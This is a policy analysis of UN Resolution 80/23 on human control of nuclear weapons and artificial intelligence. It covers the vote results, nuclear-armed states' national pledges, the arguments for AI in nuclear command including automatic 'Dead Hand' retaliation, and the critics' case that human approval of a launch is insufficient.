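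The first paragraph names no country, so it covers all nine nuclear-armed states. The second uses the term "nuclear-weapon States", which in the NPT means only five of them. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could reasonably say that it does not ask them to publish anything.

"Demands" is also a strong word, since the General Assembly can only recommend here. The resolution creates no legal duty and assigns no one to check compliance. Its practical effect depends on the third paragraph, which refers the subject to other meetings. The NPT Review Conference was an obvious candidate, so when Guterres asked its delegates in April to take up nuclear weapons and new technologies, he was following a course the Assembly had already set.

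### Who voted for it

The General Assembly first votes on disarmament texts in its First Committee, where every member has a seat, and then again in a full session. The committee approved this one on 6 November 2025 and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December. Opponents also forced separate votes on two paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results, shown here as votes for, votes against and abstentions:

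| Text | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 |
| Preamble paragraph on AI's technical faults | 94-8-47 | 104-7-47 |
| Paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | 101-7-43 | 104-8-44 |

The nine votes against in the Assembly came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The nuclear-armed states' objections included that the text was premature or that it ignored the benefits of AI. The Non-Aligned Movement was also divided, since India, Pakistan and North Korea belong to it.

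A resolution supporting the TPNW passed the same day by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. It got almost as many votes in favour as the AI text but five times as many against. At least 36 of the countries that opposed the ban treaty did not vote against human control, even if many of them did not vote for it. The objection also seems to have been more to the nuclear subject than to UN discussion of military AI, since a general resolution on military AI passed that day by 167 to 5, and France and the United Kingdom were not among the five. Russia and the United States voted against both AI resolutions, so their objection went beyond the nuclear subject.

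The subject was due back in the Assembly in autumn 2026. On 3 November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, "Mexico seeks to stop AI deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction"). That category normally includes chemical and biological weapons, so it may be broader in scope than Resolution 80/23. It is unclear whether the initiative took the form of a new resolution, or whether the Assembly voted on one.

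### The ban treaty's conference

The TPNW's parties took up the demand at their first review conference, in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their final declaration, they warned that AI and other new technologies could "elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" if states build them into command, control and early warning systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. An Associated Press story, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), quotes the declaration. The mention of early warning is useful because Resolution 80/23 omits it and because warning is one of the areas where Saltini and colleagues expect more advanced AI to appear.

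The treaty has 75 parties. Some reports give a higher number because they include countries that have signed but not ratified it, and so are not bound by it. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended the conference, bringing the total to 147 countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

The parties to the nuclear ban treaty also called nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state" and attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). A government that relies on deterrence cannot endorse that declaration, whatever it thinks about AI. Resolution 80/23 was better designed to win over the nuclear-armed states because it kept human control separate from the question of whether deterrence works, but they still did not vote for it.

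### Can the norm form without them?

The main weakness of the position is that the rule concerns only the conduct of nuclear-armed states, none of which has accepted it in this form. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step towards risk reduction, held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

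Supporters reply that norms can form before powerful states join. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that the resolution has created expectations about responsible conduct and a place to discuss them. It also cites the opposition of four of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states as a sign that they took the resolution seriously even though it is non-binding. That is possible, but governments also vote against resolutions simply because they dislike the wording.

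Supporters can point to some precedents. China and France joined the NPT only in 1992, 22 years after it entered into force, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, although it never ratified the test-ban treaty. But the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom helped write the NPT, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed the test ban. Other countries may also be able to detect a nuclear test with seismometers, but they cannot observe the software inside another state's command centre.

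The TPNW is a closer comparison because the nuclear-armed states rejected it from the start. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the December conference had already influenced those states. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. These measures matter to the people affected, but they do not change how Britain or France commands its weapons, and the timing alone does not show that the conference caused them.

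In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, Flatoff (2026) told the conference on behalf of the Arms Control Association that the TPNW had strengthened norms against nuclear threats, use and testing but "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. On AI, Flatoff asked the parties to press the five nuclear-weapon states to begin technical talks on safe operating practices and to report regularly on their progress. The five could do that without joining the TPNW or changing their votes on Resolution 80/23.

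## The nuclear-armed states' case for national pledges instead

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of the seven voted for Resolution 80/23, which calls for much the same thing. They prefer to make their own pledges, in their own words. No government has argued for this preference at length. Delegations gave their reasons in explanations of vote, which are speeches of a few minutes, and left out some of the better arguments for their position.

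### What they have promised

| Date | Who | Form | What people will control or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Joint working paper | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| 16 November 2024 | China, United States | Each side's summary of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
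| 2024 | United States | Act of Congress | "Positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions |
| 2025 | Pakistan | Views sent to the UN | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 3 November 2025 | India | Explanation of vote | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| By April 2026 | Russia | National report to the Review Conference | A decisive role for "human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field |
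| 2026 | United States | National report to the Review Conference | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes all of these statements except India's and Pakistan's. It describes the 2022 paper as a submission to the General Assembly's First Committee, but the document number, NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70, shows that the three governments filed it at the tenth NPT Review Conference. They therefore once considered an NPT meeting a suitable place for this promise, although a working paper states only its sponsors' views and needs nobody else's agreement.

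The US-Chinese understanding covers less than the 2022 paper, since it mentions only the decision itself. In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul, including the United States, adopted a "blueprint for action" that echoed the 2022 wording. China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in a private meeting with Biden. China may have disliked the broader wording or preferred to deal with the United States directly.

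Biden left office nine weeks after that meeting, and the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 did not renew the understanding.

The 2024 American law is harder to drop because a president would need Congress to repeal it. It sets a US policy that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's orders requires human action. That principle does not cover the warnings and advice that lead a president to give an order.

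Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article from before the conference opened on 27 April, describes Russia's promise as encouraging and as the first Russian statement of its kind that the writer had seen. (Kimball dates the report to May, but it was evidently public earlier.) The article is scathing about much of the rest of the report, so the praise carries some weight. But the Russian passage refers to "technological progress" without naming AI, and its word "involvement" could mean much less than control.

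The United States had not yet submitted its own report when that article appeared. In the report it later submitted, the Trump administration kept the main idea of the 2022 paper, which the Biden administration had signed. The American promise has therefore continued under a new president, unlike American support for the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

### The votes against

France spoke on behalf of the United Kingdom, the United States and itself on 31 October 2025, just after the First Committee voted. (Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but the committee's timetable puts it on 31 October.) France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) contains one objection, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence repeats the 2022 pledge almost word for word.

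The objection is accurate. The only benefit the resolution mentions is that AI might help verify disarmament, and Mexico probably left the others out on purpose. It argued in the committee that governments should avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, because talk of efficiency encourages militarisation. Acheson (2025) quotes the remark in *Tech Won't Save Us*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will. The benefits are already practical for the United States. According to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

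Still, the lack of a paragraph on benefits is a weak reason to vote against a demand that the three governments say they already meet. Australia, an American ally, also wanted more in the resolution about AI's opportunities but voted for it. It told the committee that the resolution would signal the need for human control and for openness about nuclear policy, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

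Russia made a fuller case at the same meeting, the day before the vote. Its delegate said that governments should not separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject mainly among themselves because it is so sensitive. The delegate also called the resolution premature. Governments have not agreed on what counts as AI or as human control, so any commitment using those terms could be read in different ways.

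Disagreement over how to define AI is a real problem. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) counts only systems trained on large datasets as AI in nuclear command, which excludes programs that follow rules written in advance. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses the term for any computing technique that solves problems which once required human thought. The rule-based programs that now process missile warnings fall outside the first definition and arguably inside the second. A government could accept Resolution 80/23 under one definition while its critics used the other.

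But national pledges have the same problem. Russia's terms, "involvement" and "judgment", are no easier to define than "human control". A government that writes its own pledge can also decide what the words mean, so the pledge does little to reassure its rivals.

Russia's argument about the forum is stronger in principle than in practice. Only nuclear-armed states can change how they command their weapons, and they can discuss secrets with each other that they would never reveal to the General Assembly. Yet according to Strategic Simplicity, Russia's national report rules out working on risk reduction through the group of five nuclear-weapon states, the forum to which Russia wanted to move the subject. Kimball adds that the major nuclear-armed states have never held sustained talks on how to put a human in the loop in practice.

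The United States has a broader objection that does not appear in the joint statement. In the committee's debate on AI generally, according to Acheson, it rejected "all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over the technology. France and the United Kingdom evidently disagree, since neither voted against the general resolution on military AI. That may be why the three could agree on only one mild objection to the nuclear text.

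The American delegation also doubted that more diplomacy of this kind would help. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) said that disarmament was not suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and blamed China and Russia instead. The remark was about disarmament as a whole, but it could apply to another resolution on nuclear risk. Mexico had tried to head off such complaints by telling the committee that its draft would not set up a new process or add to the UN's budget.

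Neither the three Western governments nor Russia complained about the disarmament language in the AI resolution, although the Western governments criticised other drafts on the same day for implying that any nuclear use would devastate all mankind. Tying human control to disarmament may have made the resolution less attractive to these governments, but they did not give that as a reason.

Israel and North Korea also voted against the resolution. Neither is on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their votes on it.

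### The abstentions

India agreed with the substance of the resolution. Its delegate said humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI in nuclear command raises questions. But India said the concepts needed more discussion, AI might improve nuclear command, and governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records the speech.

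India would probably give up little by accepting the rule today. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons and the country's military AI is at an early stage. In the same analysis, the foundation warns that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while its rivals adopt new technology. The rule could constrain India later if China or Pakistan automated more of its own nuclear command.

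According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan mainly objected that the resolution was too narrow, because AI could affect nuclear risks outside command systems. Pakistan had explained this concern in views it sent to the UN earlier in 2025. AI that analyses surveillance data could give a government false confidence that it can find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and so tempt it to strike first. A rule about who controls that government's own weapons would not prevent this misjudgment.

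Pakistan does not really belong with the states that prefer national pledges. It urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control and proposed that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, work on a commitment to it. It also suggested banning the use of AI to manipulate data in nuclear command systems or to target those systems. These proposals are more ambitious than Resolution 80/23, but the Conference works by consensus, so any member, including Pakistan, could block the result. France complained in its statement that two countries had prevented talks there on a ban on producing bomb material "for decades".

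China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Commenting on a separate Japanese draft, China told the committee that openness about nuclear forces should be voluntary, and that countries with different forces and security problems should not all have to meet one standard. Pakistan objected to the AI resolution on similar grounds, saying it overlooked differences in what countries disclose about their command systems.

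Secrecy matters more to a country with a small arsenal, because it depends partly on hiding its weapons and its plans for using them. If China revealed which of its warning systems relied on AI, an enemy would know where to feed in false data. But Resolution 80/23 calls only for published policies and voluntary reports. The secrecy argument is stronger against inspections, which the resolution does not propose.

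Japan has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for protection. It said the topic was important, praised Mexico for consulting countries that disagreed, and abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. In the same speech, Japan said it voted against the TPNW resolution because changing reality requires engaging with the nuclear-weapon states. The same reasoning would apply to a rule on AI that none of those states supports. Australia, another American ally, reached the opposite conclusion in its vote.

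Switzerland voted for the resolution, but its criticisms were more precise than most of the opponents' objections. It said the resolution did not address what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about next steps. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical faults, which it thought confused ordinary computer problems, such as malfunctions and intrusions, with weaknesses specific to AI.

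### How far the pledges go

The best argument for pledges is that they come from the governments that can keep them. Washington learns something about China from Xi's promise to an American president that it cannot learn from a vote by Mexico or Austria. Pledges are also quick. Biden and Xi announced theirs after one meeting, while Mexico consulted other governments from July to October 2025 without winning over any nuclear-armed state.

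A common text might even lower the standard. If all nine nuclear-armed states had to agree on one sentence, they might settle for the US-Chinese wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, France and the United Kingdom already promise more.

Mexico tried to accommodate the nuclear-armed states. Egypt told the committee that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's original ambition, and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway. The Observer Research Foundation concludes that the major nuclear powers opposed the resolution to avoid commitments that might limit them later. This explanation fits the votes better than the complaint about AI's benefits does, and it supports the criticism that national pledges are too easy to change.

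The United States removed a promise of human control from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it drafted in 2023. The declaration, which Bruun and colleagues date to 9 November 2023, is a set of voluntary guidelines for other governments to endorse. The original draft said that governments should keep human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, in the same words as the 2022 paper, but the published version has no such sentence, according to Kimball.

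Kimball gives no reason for the cut. It may have been innocent, since most of the countries that might endorse the declaration had no nuclear weapons to control. The United States also did not abandon the promise, which appeared again in the Seoul blueprint the following year. But Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither country joined the declaration produced by the next summit in that series, held in Spain in February 2026. Within three years, the United States had gone from joining international texts on military AI to declining one, without breaking any obligation.

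Within months of voting against Resolution 80/23, Russia and the United States did part of what it asks by submitting written statements about human involvement to an NPT meeting. The resolution may have encouraged them, but the 2010 Review Conference had already called for national reports, so both could submit one without accepting the General Assembly's demand.

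## The case that AI makes nuclear command safer

France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that Resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits, but they listed none in their joint statement. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, wants AI to sort data and inform commanders faster. Supporters argue that better information makes a mistaken launch less likely. A much smaller group wants an AI system that could retaliate by itself if an attack cut off the president, but most supporters of AI for warning and analysis reject that idea.

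### What Strategic Command has said

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, made the case to military intelligence and computing staff in October 2024. He said in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024) that the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI, so that leaders could respond to complex situations in time.

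Much of the speech was about more mundane problems: staff still typed in some data by hand, sources came in incompatible formats, and new systems waited a long time for permission to operate. Cotton thought AI could help leaders get complete and consistent information, but it would need usable data first. Cotton also asked for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", which could happen if, for example, a tool built for ordinary intelligence work began to shape what nuclear commanders see.

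In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which implies that the gap remained. The new commander, Admiral Richard Correll, went further in the March 2026 statement, calling AI integral to the command's mission. In a passage that Kimball quotes, Correll said that AI and machine learning (software that learns from data) were "enabling the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". This is good evidence that the command uses AI for analysis, but it does not show which nuclear systems contain AI, because Strategic Command also does intelligence work, planning and electronic warfare.

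Outside accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* reports that China, Russia and the United States are installing AI for data analysis and decision support in their nuclear command systems. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points. Both could be right if the tools are being added piecemeal. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both the United States and China as opaque about which tools they use.

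### Sensor data and false alarms

Sorting sensor data is the best-established use. In the 1950s the United States built an air defence network called SAGE, whose large computers turned radar data into aircraft tracks. Later, software filtered clutter out of missile-warning radar, and by the 1970s it detected the heat of missile engines in satellite data. Hays expects AI to extend this work by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data and finding patterns that people would miss. NORAD's Pathfinder program already merges data from hundreds of sensors. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) accepts that AI improves warning and speeds up decisions, but also finds that it creates new vulnerabilities.

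The main objection is that merging many sources into one clear picture can hide doubtful evidence. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that this could give leaders "false confidence" in what they see. In response, Hays proposes building systems that show how they reached an assessment and having independent teams attack them in tests. Hays concedes that a system's output gets harder to explain as AI becomes more capable.

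Fewer false alarms would be the most valuable benefit, but there is less evidence for it. AI might learn to tell a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and Hays says the military is exploring the use of AI in early warning.

Rhombus Power, a contractor, says it helped calm the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a Politico article (Hirsch, 2025), reports the company's claim that it identified activity at Pakistani bases that India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The company sells this kind of analysis, so its claim is weak evidence, but the example shows how AI could prevent a war without being connected to a launch system.

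Nobody can test such software on a real nuclear attack. Even supporters of automated retaliation admit that a program can't learn from repeated nuclear wars the way it can master the board game Go by playing it over and over. Developers have to rely on simulated attacks, which may differ from real ones. They also have to decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real attack. Better software could reduce both errors, but an enemy could also corrupt its training data or feed it false signals.

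Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, argued that critics of AI expect perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink. Layers of checks have prevented disaster so far, and Lowther would put AI inside similar layers. This is a good argument for using AI as an extra check alongside infrared satellites and radar, but a poor one for using it to merge their data before anyone has compared them, because a single fault could then corrupt several layers at once.

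### More time for the president

One night in 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to say that 200 Soviet missiles were on their way. As Brzezinski later told it, he had two more minutes to verify the report and then four to wake the president, go through the options and get a decision. The aide called back with a minute to spare to say it was a false alarm. If software could verify such a report in seconds, the president might have more time to decide.

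Cotton's decision-support tools were in development in 2024. Hays has only proposed another tool, something like a war game running in near real time, which would simulate a rival's reactions and show options that advisers had overlooked.

AI could save only a little time in a Russian missile attack, because it could shorten only the work done in the about 17 minutes between radar confirmation and the last moment for sending a launch order. But even two extra minutes would matter to a president.

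The president might not get those minutes, though. Kimball argues that faster processing allows faster operations, which can leave too little time for human oversight. Hays warns of the same effect and compares it to the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with a highly automated combat system that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hays would design the software to improve decisions rather than speed them up, for example by showing a leader several trade-offs, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice. That only works if the government wants slower decisions. In June 2025 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told technology companies that "we've got to go faster", though he was talking about military technology in general.

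### Networks, repairs and locks

The United States is replacing old analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital equipment, which is easier to hack. AI could watch these networks for intruders and respond faster than a person could. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing software agents that defend military networks on their own, though Hays does not report their use in nuclear command. The objection is that each AI component gives attackers something new to corrupt. But leaving AI out would not make the networks safe, because the move to digital equipment creates openings anyway.

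AI has also been proposed as a way to reroute messages when jamming or an attack has disrupted the usual links. This could indirectly make nuclear war less likely, because a president who trusts that orders will still get through after an attack has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Hays rates the risk as medium, because automatic rerouting could bypass an important decision-maker and unintentionally shift authority to someone else. Engineers could limit the software to routes that people had approved beforehand, but it would then cope less well with unexpected damage.

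The least controversial idea is to use AI to predict when antennas and other equipment will need repair. Hays puts this in the lowest risk category but does not report that the military is doing it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that lower-risk uses have small stakes, clear tests of success and time for a person to review the result. Companies also pursue them commercially, and operators can isolate them if they fail. Maintenance fits this description well, and the main objection is that it does little to prevent a mistaken launch. The uses that could improve safety the most, such as missile warning, are also the hardest to make safe because the stakes are enormous and there is almost no time for review.

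Lin also argues that AI could strengthen human control by helping guard access to the weapons. Most American weapons have electronic locks that keep them unusable without the right codes. Hays suggests that AI might check the codes more thoroughly or notice tampering, but adds that the locks were designed to slow people down, and software built for speed could defeat that purpose.

### The proposal for automatic retaliation

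Strategic Command has repeatedly ruled out automated launch. Cotton said in the 2024 speech that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Earlier that year, according to The Washington Times (2024), Cotton said American forces may not use AI to authorise nuclear operations, although China and Russia might not have the same limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* reports that Cotton joked in November, "We do not have a WOPR," referring to the computer that controls the American arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

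Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, a company that puts AI into defensive weapons, told Hirsch that AI should be "nowhere near nuclear command and control".

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, disagreed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They worried that new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. Quoting a RAND engineer, they wrote that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, less than half the time a submarine-launched missile takes. Six minutes is a worst case. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in that time, so an enemy would have to launch it from fairly near its target.

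Lowther and McGiffin considered an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for different attacks, and order the launch. They also considered three other solutions: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure.

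The purpose of this is deterrence. An enemy might try to kill the president and destroy the command system so that nobody could order retaliation, but the attack gains nothing if retaliation is certain anyway. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine, traces this logic to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that responds automatically. An enemy that knows about the box has no reason to test whether the other side's leaders will lose their nerve.

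This argument works only against an enemy who is deciding whether to attack. A false alarm involves no such decision, so no threat can prevent it, and an automatic system might answer it with a real launch. The proposal lowers the risk of deliberate attack but raises the risk of accidental war. It makes sense only if a successful surprise attack on the command system is the more likely danger, and Lowther and McGiffin do not show that it is. A rebuttal in War on the Rocks calls the idea "a recipe for disaster" and says they misjudged the threat and expected too much of future machines.

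American submarines also make retaliation likely without any new system. Lowther worries that their crews need an order, and that both the peacetime communications and the sturdier emergency links might fail before the president could send one. That is a good reason to strengthen the links and plan who takes over if the president dies, but it does not show that a machine should give the order.

### Perimeter and the later version

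The Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which went into service in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Lowther and McGiffin say Soviet leaders were to activate it only if they feared losing control of their forces. Its sensors monitored for nuclear flashes and surges of radioactivity over Moscow, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an Atlantic article reprinted by Reader Supported News.

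Sources disagree about what would have happened next. The Atlantic article describes all remaining Soviet missiles launching once the sensors detected an attack. According to another article in War on the Rocks, if Perimeter could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking official operating it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls it "semiautomated", which fits the second account better. If that account is right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the decision to a person, who would have had little information and nobody to consult.

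Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told Hirsch in 2025 that he believed it was operational. According to some media reports, it now uses AI, but the public evidence is inconclusive. A system that hands the decision to a duty officer would be compatible with Russia's promise that human judgement plays a decisive role.

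New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that leaders are especially unlikely to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that Perimeter is a counterexample. Perimeter may also offer some support for the deterrence argument. Lowther and McGiffin write that once the United States knew about Perimeter, it signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly, but they do not show that Perimeter was the reason.

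They repeated their call in War on the Rocks in March 2024. By 2025, the version Lowther described to Hirsch was closer to Perimeter. The system in the 2019 proposal would assess an incoming attack and choose the response itself. In the later version, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different scenarios and programmers would enter those decisions, but the system would act on them only if it lost contact with the president. This keeps the president in charge for longer, but it relies heavily on a communications link that a fault or cyberattack could also break.

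Lowther also pointed out that presidents have not taken part in nuclear war games since Ronald Reagan, so a president might face the choice for the first time with five minutes to make it. "I can't think of a worse time to learn on the job," Lowther said. Regular practice would help with that without requiring an automatic system.

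## The case that human approval of a launch is not enough

Most people who want AI in nuclear command reject Lowther's automatic system, and the governments that have made pledges promise that a person will decide. Critics say these pledges are not enough. A president with sole authority to fire can still do so by mistake if software supplied the warning, the analysis and the list of options. Keeping a human in the loop means that a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. In July 2026, at a meeting of Nobel laureates near Rome, Kimball called this safeguard necessary but "clearly insufficient".

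According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase has historically meant that people in nuclear command checked the information from warning systems and dealt with technical faults, as well as making the launch decision. Shanahan explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. The US-Chinese understanding of 2024 covers only deciding, not the planning and monitoring that determine what the decision-maker sees.

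Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan's article is mostly about the systems around them, such as intelligence software and conventional weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* draws a less worrying conclusion from similar facts. It argues that armed forces are buying AI to save money, time and staff, and that they don't feel those pressures in nuclear war-fighting. That may be true, but it does not answer Shanahan's point that the output of ordinary time-saving tools can reach nuclear commanders.

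### How a person could approve a mistaken launch

A false warning is the most familiar way human approval could fail. In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch to the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. The screen read "high reliability", according to the World Economic Forum (2018), but Petrov reported a false alarm. The system then showed several more launches. The Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier, which may have made it easier to doubt. An officer who had watched an AI system give correct answers for years would have less reason to overrule it. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), people also cannot easily trace how a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, reaches a result. Operators might therefore lack both the time and the information to challenge that result.

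An enemy, or a third party that wants a war, could also cause the mistake on purpose, without breaking into a nuclear network. Shanahan's examples are faked audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis, and disinformation written by language models to distort the signs that analysts watch for. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and paid particular attention to attacks on staff. An attacker could use AI to identify people who work with nuclear weapons from their phone and app data, then deceive or threaten each of them through private messages.

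Errors can also build up without an attacker. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise reports on a rival's missile brigades, and the summary includes a false claim that the brigades have left their bases. A second office repeats the claim without saying where it came from. To the president's advisers, the claim then appears to come from two sources. Shanahan calls such failures cascading effects. He thinks language models pose a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear command suggests, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Language models have improved a great deal since that article appeared, but users also have less reason to check a more reliable model's output.

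Software could also write the options that a president chooses from. Kimball reports that some advocates of AI argue it could help commanders and the president select nuclear and non-nuclear responses to an attack. With little time to act, they might receive a menu of "adaptive targeting" countermoves devised by algorithms. The president would still decide, but only among the choices on the menu. Presidents already choose from a book of strike options that other people wrote, but planners can check those options long before anyone needs them. Nobody would have time to check one that a program generated minutes earlier. New Paradigms Forum sees an advantage in the same tool. A president who wants to spare certain targets can get very little new planning done in a few minutes today, and software might show the likely civilian deaths from each alternative. The same program could have both effects,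 and which mattered more would depend on how much time the president had.

Time pressure makes all of these problems worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Kimball and Shanahan both expect it to be strongest in frightened, rushed leaders. Neither measures the bias, though experimenters have tried to.

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications or software. According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. If an enemy then hacked a shared network to slow a conventional campaign, it might appear to be disabling the nuclear arsenal, and the president could order a nuclear strike in response. Kimball also warns that badly configured software meant for conventional operations could cause an accidental nuclear launch. Such a launch would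 bypass human approval, so this risk is an argument for better safeguards on the launch systems themselves.

The last route does not require a software error. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a first strike. If AI could sort through enough sensor data to locate them reliably, their owner might fear losing the ability to retaliate. In a crisis it could decide to launch its missiles before they were destroyed, and in calmer times it could build more weapons. This danger comes from the country that thinks its missiles are being hunted, whereas Pakistan's worry, described earlier, was about false confidence in the country hunting them.

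Shanahan puts this conditionally and does not show that anyone can track submarines this way. Quantum sensors raise a similar possibility. Shaw and colleagues point to Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, when drones launched from civilian trucks struck five Russian airbases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. The attack shows that cheap conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces deep inside a country, but bombers parked at a known base are much easier to find than a submarine at sea. Fear alone might still cause trouble, since a government acts on what it believes its rival can do.

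Tracking is the best example of a risk the pledges don't cover. Even if every government involved kept its promise of human control and used no AI in its own launch system, a leader could still choose to fire first.

### The proposed remedies

Kimball's proposals go well beyond a promise about the final decision:

- Governments would keep AI tools for early warning and launch support physically disconnected from launch authority, as part of a set of "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval.
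- They would not use AI-assisted software to choose targets, either for war plans drawn up in peacetime or for new strikes during a war.
- They would give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation and agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.
- They would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on which AI tools they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks. The group could then consider further restrictions.

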